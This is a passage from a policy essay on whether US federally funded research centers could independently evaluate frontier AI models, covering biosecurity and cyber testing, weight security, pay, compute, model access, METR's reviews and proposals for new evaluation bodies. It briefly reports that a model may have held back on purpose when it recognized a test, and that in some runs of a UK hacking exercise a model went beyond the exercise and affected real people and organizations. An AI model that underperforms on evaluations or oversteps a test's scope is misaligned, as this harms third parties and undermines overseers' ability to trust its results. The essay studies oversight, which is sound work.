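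In June 2026 RAND moved on to AI agents, which are models that can operate other software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on specialized biology programs that normally take expertise to use. The agents could choose suitable programs and begin to work with them, which could make the programs accessible to less skilled people. The study does not show that an agent could design anything dangerous, and the researchers recommended testing that directly.

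*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* helps reconcile these findings by separating the stages of an attack. By mid-2026, models helped so much with basic information that older tests could hardly measure further improvement. They also helped substantially with design. Their effect on a complete attack, from idea to execution, was still small and uncertain, and did not rise steadily from one model to the next. RAND's 2024 result is therefore out of date as a description of the information models can provide, but nobody has shown that models make a complete attack much easier.

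RAND has also applied these methods outside biology and studied how officials might respond. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on hacking and recommends that regulators make developers report how much their models help attackers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) matches dangerous abilities that tools might acquire with policy responses, so that officials can prepare in advance.

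RAND does much of its AI work outside its four FFRDCs, so it does not need a federal sponsor's approval for each study.

### Protecting model weights

RAND's most directly useful work for AI developers may be *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing employees, breaking into buildings and hacking the computers that run the model. It also defined five levels of security, ranging from one that could stop amateurs to one that could stop the best-equipped governments even if they made the theft a top priority. RAND judged that reaching the highest level would take years and help from national security agencies.

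Google DeepMind adopted these levels in its February 2025 safety framework. The framework recommended security roughly equal to RAND's second level for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

Google wrote RAND's scale into its own policy, which is better evidence of influence than the satisfaction surveys that sponsors use to judge their centers. But Google also decided which level each model needed. The policy was voluntary, and it doesn't prove that Google's security met the standard.

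RAND could do this work without testing any models. It needed people who understood computer security and how spies operate, and Washington has far more of them than it has people who can train frontier models.

### Engineering centers and national laboratories

Two memos from the Federation of American Scientists give different impressions of how ready the existing centers are for frontier AI. One, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), names four centers it considers qualified to assess frontier models: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), and the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing center. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure buildings and Pentagon contracts.

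The Federation of American Scientists' memo on a national AI laboratory argues that such work does not meet the Commerce Department's needs. The SEI concentrates on defense, and MITRE's cybersecurity center for NIST works on security rather than on testing models in general. Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mostly use AI for scientific discovery. One memo proposes that existing centers become assessors and the other proposes a new center, so each benefits from emphasizing different parts of the same record.

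**The Software Engineering Institute.** In February 2024 the SEI and OpenAI jointly wrote and published advice on testing language models' cybersecurity skills. They argued that a model can do well on a quiz about hacking and still be unable to break into a network, so testers should use realistic tasks. The collaboration gave the SEI access to people who knew the models well, but it also gave a developer a say in how others should test its products.

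**MITRE.** A year later, Michael Kouremetis and colleagues at MITRE published OCCULT, a set of tests of how well language models could assist a cyberattack. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions on attackers' methods. MITRE also tested models in simulated networks, because a high score on multiple-choice questions proves little. It did not need the developer's cooperation to test DeepSeek-R1, because anyone can download the model's weights, which is not true of the most capable American models.

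**Lincoln Laboratory** has studied AI for a long time. *Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez, Malyska and colleagues, 2019) is a broad survey of the field written for the Air Force. In 2023 Lincoln researchers measured how much electricity Meta's LLaMA language models used to produce text. The measurements are useful for planning a data center, but they do not show whether a model is safe. This work, too, depended on the developer, Meta, having shared the models' weights with researchers.

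**Los Alamos.** In July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a joint project to study how AI might help people with laboratory biology, which RAND's trial had left out. Ethan Romero-Severson, a Los Alamos scientist, and colleagues later published a trial of this kind, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by other researchers, cites both that trial and a RAND paper on the difficulties of running experiments with people and AI.

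In January 2025 OpenAI also agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer, where scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories could use it. A developer will therefore sometimes let a copy of a valuable model run inside a government laboratory. But this agreement was meant to help the laboratories with their research, which is good for OpenAI's business. An agreement that let the laboratories publish the model's weaknesses would be harder to obtain.

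By August 2025, Anthropic, the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories had built a working classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and worrying ones. It should pass a student's question about reactors, for example, but not a request for help with a weapon.

The classifier was difficult to build because the NNSA could not hand over classified information about weapons, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore provided a list of warning signs that it could safely share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations. The classifier sorted 96 percent of them correctly in early tests, and Anthropic began using it on real conversations with Claude.

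The 96 percent figure is encouraging, but artificial conversations may be easier to sort than those of a real weapons builder trying to avoid detection. The safeguard also protects only the models Anthropic runs it on. Even so, the government and the company each contributed something the other lacked.

### Secret knowledge and slow reports

Government laboratories have their clearest advantage in nuclear weapons, because so much of the knowledge is secret. Their advantage is smaller in biology. RAND used no classified information in its 2024 trial, and the team with the best plan relied on published papers. RAND's main contributions were a careful comparison and its independence, since it had no model to sell. Companies could make the same comparison, but outsiders would have more reason to doubt a reassuring result.

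The studies have often lagged behind AI development. RAND's trial, published in January 2024, used AI models from the summer of 2023, and RAND's warning at the end of 2025 concerned three models from 2024. JASON's report on AGI went out of date more slowly, but a summer study has no built-in way to revise its conclusions when the evidence changes.

By mid-2026 the developer Anthropic was running trials with experts that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists as the most relevant to the real biological risk, because they cover every stage from the idea to the attack. The paper also notes that other developers had no standard version of the test. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the general trend would suggest. The model may have been less helpful, or it may have recognized the test and held back. An independent center could repeat the trial to try to find out which,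 but it would probably need Anthropic to provide a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

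## Whether such a center could keep up with frontier AI

To repeat Anthropic's biology trial, an independent center would need researchers who understand frontier models, enough computing power to run them, and a version of Claude that the public cannot use, which only Anthropic could provide. The government could pay for the researchers and computers, though perhaps not as many as it would like.

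### People

New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most federal pay, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, was capped at $195,200 in 2025, which implies about $390,000 for a new PhD and at least $976,000 for a senior researcher. Part of this pay is usually company stock, which an FFRDC cannot offer.

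FFRDC staff work for a contractor, so the federal pay scale does not apply to them. However, the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 limits how much of any one employee's pay the government will reimburse. The limit began at $487,000 and had reached $646,000 by 2024. A contractor can pay more from other funds, and agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. A center could therefore match a company's offer to a new PhD entirely with federal money, but would need an exception to do the same for a senior researcher.

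Such a center would be limited more by its budget than by the law. The Software Engineering Institute, the Pentagon's FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon, has about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That is about $186,000 per employee, less than half of what a new PhD can earn at an AI company, and it has to cover benefits, buildings and computers as well as salaries.

If the institute replaced 50 of its staff with senior AI researchers at $976,000 each, they would cost $48.8 million a year, or 38 percent of the budget for 7 percent of the staff. That would leave about $125,000 for each of the other 650 people, including all costs. Roughly $16 million of the researchers' pay would also exceed the reimbursement limit, so Carnegie Mellon would have to raise it from donors or other sources. RAND received $59.2 million in contributions for fiscal 2025, which shows that such money exists, but donors would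 then be paying part of the salaries of people who judge AI models.

A center might not need 50 senior researchers. Ten would take about 8 percent of the same budget, and they could direct engineers who cost much less. But they would earn five times as much as the colleagues they worked beside, and few managers would want to deal with that pay gap.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that some researchers would accept lower pay. Companies often restrict what their senior researchers may study and publish, and some of these researchers have looked for university jobs that pay far less. An FFRDC could offer them important problems and the freedom to publish. However, at a defense center the sponsor reviews work before publication, so a new center would need an agreement with its sponsor that guarantees this freedom.

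Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, though it is part of the government and not a contractor. In 2025 it advertised salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for most researchers, including an allowance for technical skills. The top of that range was about $190,000, close to the American federal cap. Even so, the institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist, and Jade Leung of OpenAI as chief technology officer. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

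Some very good people will evidently join for the mission. But hiring is easier in London than in San Francisco, and a list of those who joined leaves out those who declined. Recruiting by mission also tends to attract people who already worry about AI. A center staffed mostly by them would have trouble persuading skeptics, even if they are right to worry.

The institute's testing is better evidence of its ability than its list of recruits. In 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally available models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute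 published a report on the incident in August.

So a government body that pays modest salaries found a serious problem in a leading model and made it public. It also caused some of the trouble by deliberately leaving the model connected to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. American FFRDCs have long experience isolating dangerous work and might have been more careful.

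Such a center may find it harder to keep researchers than to hire them. Researchers who leave an AI developer also stop learning about its new methods, so their knowledge quickly becomes outdated. Regular staff exchanges with developers would update that knowledge but would also create conflicts of interest.

### Computing power

A center that tests models needs far less computing power than a company that trains them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that training an industrial-scale model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while a testing program needs millions of dollars' worth of computing a year.

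A rough rule explains the gap. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model on one token takes about three times as much calculation as simply running the model on it. If a developer trains a model on D tokens and a center's tests use T tokens, then:

computation for testing ÷ computation for training ≈ T ÷ 3D

For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, tests that used 10 billion tokens would take about one six-thousandth as much computation as the training. If the training cost $300 million, the tests would cost around $50,000.

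Real tests cost more than this. Chips are less efficient when a model generates its answers one token at a time, and an agent that works for hours on a hacking task uses a great many tokens. Testers may also have to train a model a little more to find out what it can do at its best. Even if these factors made the tests 20 times as expensive, they would cost $1 million, about as much as one senior researcher.

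A center would have more difficulty studying how models acquire their abilities. If it spent $5 million a year renting chips at $3 an hour each, it could keep about 190 chips running all year. A developer that trained a model on 30,000 such chips for 90 days would use as much computing as the center could buy in 39 years. The center could train small models, as the Federation suggests, and learn something about how training works, but it could not be sure that its results applied to models thousands of times larger.

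The gap in total spending is wider still. Four technology companies were expected to spend $320 billion on AI in 2025, about 2,500 times the Software Engineering Institute's budget. Much of that money pays for serving customers, which a center would not have to do, so the ratio is a poor guide to what a center would need. But no plausible FFRDC could train its own frontier model to compare with the companies' models.

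Good tests also take time to write, however many chips a center has. In February 2025 CAISI and Scale AI, a company that sells testing services, announced a partnership to build them. Their first test, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, came out 20 months later. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

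DualChem's questions are realistic and could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesize a substance. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. They usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government needs tests no model has seen, because models learn the answers to widely distributed ones. An FFRDC is well suited to keeping such tests secret. It would also have fewer conflicts of interest than Scale, since Scale wants to sell the government more tests and Meta, an AI developer, bought a 49 percent stake in the company in 2025. But CAISI turned to Scale because it already knew how to build these tests.

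### Access to models

The government's access to AI models has improved since November 2025, when it was unclear what Google and xAI shared with the government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may provide versions with weaker safeguards or none. Such versions matter because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, as may have happened in RAND's 2024 trial.

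CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. This shows that the agreements are in use, but not how thorough the tests were or whether any delayed a release.

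In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Officials are to set a classified threshold, and the government asks developers for access to any model above it. The Federation of American Scientists says this access lasts up to 30 days before the developer first releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An unsigned draft had set 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

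Developers can refuse. Tom's Hardware reported that the order creates no license or other requirement to get approval before release. In the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump rejects "overly burdensome regulation" of the industry. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework that puts the order into effect. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said this left open which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The article's title calls the framework a de facto licensing system, so companies may feel less free to refuse than the order implies.

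Thirty days is enough for automated tests of hacking skills, particularly if the tests are ready in advance, but too short for a careful trial with people. The teams in RAND's biology trial had seven weeks, and even a JASON summer study can take six weeks. A center that wanted to run slower studies would need to keep its access to a model after release, as CAISI's agreements allow.

An FFRDC would not automatically share in any of this, because the agreements are between companies and CAISI. A developer might reasonably object if CAISI passed an unreleased model to a contractor. The center would need its own agreement, or CAISI would have to negotiate one that named the center.

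### What METR could establish

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under very different terms.

For the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

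The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders would think. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Good reviewers can therefore show that a conclusion has stronger or weaker support than a company's stated reasons suggest, but they cannot learn from the company's report what the company failed to notice or chose to leave out.

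Anthropic then greatly expanded outside access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees moved into its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question nobody could answer by testing a finished model.

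METR published two documents from this work in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer has a reason to interpret its own threshold generously, so an outsider should make this kind of judgment.

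METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that deeper access can come with limits on what evaluators may publish. METR could freely give its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect secrets that might help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed what it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust. Even with this access, METR could not settle every question, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

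An FFRDC could improve on this by giving its sponsor the redacted evidence, since it has clearances and must protect companies' secrets. The public would see no more than before, but officials could check the reasoning. However, a developer might show an FFRDC less than it showed METR because officials could see the evidence.

METR's independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. It quotes METR's admission that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research center with some of those employees. An auditor with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

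Critics are right that METR lacks authority over AI companies, but an FFRDC could not compel a company to do anything either. An FFRDC would probably also face the criticism that its staff have social ties to the industry. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them know one another, so a center that hired only people without such ties would lack the expertise it was meant to provide.

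An FFRDC would find it easier to meet the financial standards that evaluators have proposed for themselves. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, says that no developer should own, govern, or do other significant business with an organization that evaluates it, or base that organization's pay on its findings. The rules for defense FFRDCs already forbid most of this. The paper also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods. Existing centers would find those conditions harder to meet, since their first duty is to report to a sponsor.

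### Whether companies act on what testers find

Even a well-staffed center with good access might have little effect. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three coauthors looked for public evidence that outside evaluations had changed what companies or governments did. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, and picked out 211 that described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

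Of the 211 findings, 179 met the paper's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, the paper found no specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but took binding action in only one case.

The 86 percent figure probably overstates how often companies ignored a problem. A response counted only if the company published it and explicitly credited the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a flaw, as companies have reason to do, would count as having done nothing. Some findings may also have been wrong or have concerned models that were about to be replaced.

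But a secret fix is of limited use to outsiders, who cannot check that it works. The authors compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal rules for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Better research alone would not create those rules. The Air Force's contracts obliged missile makers to follow Aerospace's technical direction.

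### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Cryptography is one of the few technical subjects in which the US government has employed many of the best experts for decades. The National Security Agency (NSA) has long been among the country's largest employers of mathematicians. The Institute for Defense Analyses has run a research center on codes for the NSA since the late 1950s, and that center is now part of an FFRDC. At times these experts were far ahead of academics. In the 1970s, the NSA and IBM knew of a powerful method for attacking ciphers that academics did not publish until about 1990.

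Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated on December 5 that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software update can remove them. The companies told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government considered the findings important enough for a public warning. The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret.

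Officials have not been entirely clear about the danger. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. But in its own notice that day, the NSA warned of "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two statements may be compatible if an attack would take years to prepare or would work only against certain systems, but outsiders cannot tell whether either is the case.

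It is also unclear whether the NSA already knew about some of the weaknesses, since it has kept such knowledge to itself before. If it did not know, its decades of expertise, secure buildings and steady funding were not enough to keep up with two companies that had better models.

The government's cryptographers are still useful. Checking an attack is usually much easier than finding one, and the cryptographers, presumably unlike the companies, know which military and diplomatic systems depend on the affected mathematics. A center on frontier AI could similarly confirm a developer's discovery and work out whom it endangers, but it would rely on the developer to report the discovery.

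To look for such weaknesses itself, the center would need a frontier model whose safeguards permitted it. Anthropic and OpenAI are now strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that they will not assist with new attacks on widely used cryptography. This precaution is sensible, but it means government researchers would need a special version rather than an ordinary subscription, and the companies would decide whether to provide it.

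The remedy was already available. The companies and the NSA want everyone to move quickly to NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics that the discoveries do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. NIST began developing the standards in 2016 to prepare for quantum computers, and did not know that AI would make the work urgent. It invited cryptographers from around the world to submit designs and attack one another's, and published the first standards in 2024.

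## Proposals for AI, tested against the record

NIST could spend eight years on its new encryption standards because powerful quantum computers were still some way off. A center for testing frontier AI models would have much less time. Leading developers released about eighteen of these models between October 2025 and June 2026, roughly one every two weeks, according to the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). A center would have to start soon and work quickly, and the proposals differ a good deal on both points.

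### A new laboratory for the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory. It would study how models work, develop tests that could become international standards, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, and advise the department on exports. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns Commerce much of this work, and nearly two fifths of the plan's recommendations involve the department. Commerce sponsors only one FFRDC, the small cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST.

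The Federation describes two versions of the laboratory. A prototype would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as MITRE's cybersecurity center. It could do some useful testing but not everything Commerce needs. The Federation doesn't estimate a budget for the full laboratory, but cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year. CAISI would supervise either version and exchange staff with it.

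The laboratory's export work fits badly with its testing, because it would help Commerce sell American AI abroad while examining the same products. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role in nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics doubted that it could both promote and regulate an industry. The laboratory would not regulate anyone, but finding a leading American model unsafe would embarrass Commerce, its sponsor, which would be trying to export that model.

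### The legal tests for a new center

Commerce could probably create the laboratory without a new law, and the yearly ban on new defense FFRDCs would not affect it. But the laboratory would have to meet several requirements in the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

The sponsoring agency must show that existing sources cannot meet the need effectively. The Federation argues that companies and universities do only part of the work. Its memos conflict on whether existing centers could do the rest, so a contractor that opposed the laboratory could quote one memo against the other. The test is rarely much of an obstacle, though. GAO found that agencies renewing their centers had passed it with some fairly undemanding searches for other sources.

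The government must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work. The Federation gives this job to CAISI, but CAISI receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

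If CAISI could not tell good work from bad, it would have as little control over a new FFRDC as the Air Force had over Lincoln Laboratory in the 1950s, when it had nobody to replace the laboratory's engineers. The new FFRDC would therefore depend on CAISI's competence and could not substitute for it.

Funding has to be reasonably steady, so Congress would probably have to provide it every year. Even the prototype would cost more than the agency that supervised it.

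The operator must be free of organizational conflicts of interest. The Federation suggests a university or a nonprofit, perhaps one that already specializes in measuring AI. A specialist would bring experience but might have contracts with developers, which the sponsoring agreement would have to limit.

Commerce must publish at least three notices over 90 days, describing the center and asking for comments, and the White House's procurement office must review the plan. Commerce could avoid choosing a new operator by widening the mission of MITRE's cybersecurity center, but changing a center's basic purpose requires the same notices.

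In past cases the whole process took about 12 to 18 months. Commerce published its first notice for the cybersecurity center on April 22, 2013, and awarded MITRE the contract 17 months later, on September 24, 2014. At the rate the Atlantic Council reported, developers would release about 38 frontier models in that time. The laboratory could still be useful, since good testing methods can outlast the models they were written for, but it could not help with any model that worries officials today.

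### A rapid response team

An existing center could start sooner than a new one. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) advised the president to set up an AI "rapid response team" inside an existing center. The Commerce Department would be the lead sponsor, with support from departments such as Defense and Energy. The team would keep a list of AI incidents and flaws, test models, circulate warnings and coordinate the response to emergencies, including secret ones. The committee did not name a center or estimate the staff and budget.

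Its precedent was the Computer Emergency Response Team, which DARPA set up at the Software Engineering Institute in 1988 after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The committee reports that the team had basic capabilities within several months. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, now supports that work, while the Pentagon remains the institute's sponsor.

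This is good evidence that an existing center can take on urgent work quickly and later find a second agency to pay for it. But the computer team mostly dealt with software already in use, so many outsiders could find and report flaws, while only the developer can provide an unreleased AI model. Within weeks of the committee's advice, the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and put it inside NIST instead of an FFRDC.

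### Defense centers as outside assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security design classified tests of models' hacking capabilities, and its director then decides which models exceed the threshold. The director must consult other officials, but none of them can veto the decision. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security called it "a mystery" that CAISI was not at least a co-leader. He also doubted that giving an intelligence agency this role would reassure allies who might buy American technology.

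The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and doesn't make clear what resources the testing would have.

In October 2026 Mingyan Liu proposed, in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, that defense FFRDCs do the testing. Liu argues that nobody outside the agencies can now catch a mistake, which could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. The plan also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. It would use MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing center, all under their existing agreements with the Pentagon. An assessment would have five steps:

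1. The agencies that the order names write the classified tests.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Pentagon orders an assessment from one of the centers, and the developer gives that center access.
3. The center runs the tests on isolated, secure computers and keeps full records.
4. For each standard, the center reports to its sponsor that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or remains undetermined.
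5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

Liu suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, or starting with a smaller one-year pilot. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years a year, less than 1 percent of what Congress allows the defense centers. Of these, 20 to 30 would go to testing 15 to 30 models, roughly one staff-year per model, or a dozen people working for a month. That could just about keep up with the Atlantic Council's rate of 27 new models a year, many of which would not need a full assessment. Liu describes the staffing figures as very general and hypothetical.

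The plan separates testing from deciding less than it seems to. The NSA would still make the decision and help write the tests, and it belongs to the department that pays all four centers. The Institute for Defense Analyses has a long history of work for the NSA, which makes it an odd choice to check the agency's judgment. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors write reports and agencies decide. FedRAMP shows that this division of labor is practical, but it is a poor precedent for independence because cloud companies generally choose and pay their assessors.

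The order's narrow scope would also limit the centers. It covers hacking skills but not biology, and applies only to models that a developer plans to release. James Sanders, also of the Center for a New American Security, warned that the second limit could encourage developers to keep more models for internal use.

### A JASON for AI

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a JASON devoted to AI. The existing group may not need a new mandate, because Congress told the Pentagon in 2019 to consult it on "existential and technologically-amplified threats", as the Federation of American Scientists noted. An agency that wanted JASON to examine developers' safety tests next summer could order the study, provided the Pentagon keeps the group's contract going. President Trump has instead commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members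 he appoints, whereas JASON chooses its own.

### An enlarged CAISI

The government could also do the work itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The center would have its own computers, cut off from the internet and protected to the highest of RAND's five security levels, so that developers could safely hand over their models' weights. It would take more than 18 months to reach full capacity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year.

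CAISI already has agreements with developers and experience testing their models, which a new FFRDC would lack. It also has some support in Congress. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But federal pay limits would make hiring harder for CAISI than for an FFRDC.

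The greater worry is political control. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might change or tone down its findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer tie to the president could bring the center more money and prominence. The former officials were anonymous. Firmer evidence of a problem is that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

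The plan to enlarge CAISI would make its director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, which could bring the center even closer to the White House. An urgent warning would reach the president faster, but a president who disliked the warning would have direct control over the person who gave it.

### Private evaluators and company testing

Developers now choose and pay most of the private firms that test their models. When the Commerce Department's NTIA asked for public comments on AI accountability, some people warned that auditors can become captured by the companies that hire them, according to its *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024). To address this, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, collect fees from developers that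 opted in, and decide which evaluator assessed which company.

With a clearinghouse, an evaluator would no longer need to please one client to get the next job. But evaluators as a group would still depend on the industry for money, and a developer that disliked a harsh assessment could presumably opt out. NTIA's commenters also said there were too few qualified evaluators. Accreditation is practical, since Singapore's AI Verify Foundation already offers it to firms that test generative AI applications (*AI Tester Accreditation*), but testing a company's chatbot is much easier than determining whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

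Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the clearinghouse plan, argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so private evaluators should do the testing under federal oversight. The same argument favors a contractor-run FFRDC over CAISI. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and officials could try to influence results by choosing which evaluators to accredit.

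The last option is to keep relying mainly on the developers, who know their models best and can test them throughout training. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation called a reported White House plan to prioritize company experts "sensible", but asked the administration to add independent researchers. In September Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

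Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that the companies racing to sell AI models also decide whether they are safe. But oversight that relies on company testing can still include outsiders. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

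### How the designs compare

The marks in this table are judgments based on the record so far. Speed means how soon a body could begin useful work.

| Design | Independence from sellers | Independence from the sponsor | Current expertise | Access to models | Speed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Defense FFRDCs under EO 14409 | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
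| Rapid response team in an existing FFRDC | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| JASON study | Medium | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Enlarged CAISI | High | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Accredited private evaluators | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Developers' own testing | Low | Low | High | High | High | Medium |

The FFRDC designs offer strong independence from sellers because the centers may not compete with companies, although the new laboratory would need extra limits on its operator. CAISI also has no products to sell. JASON's members can consult for industry, and outsiders cannot see what they must disclose. Private evaluators would depend on developers' fees.

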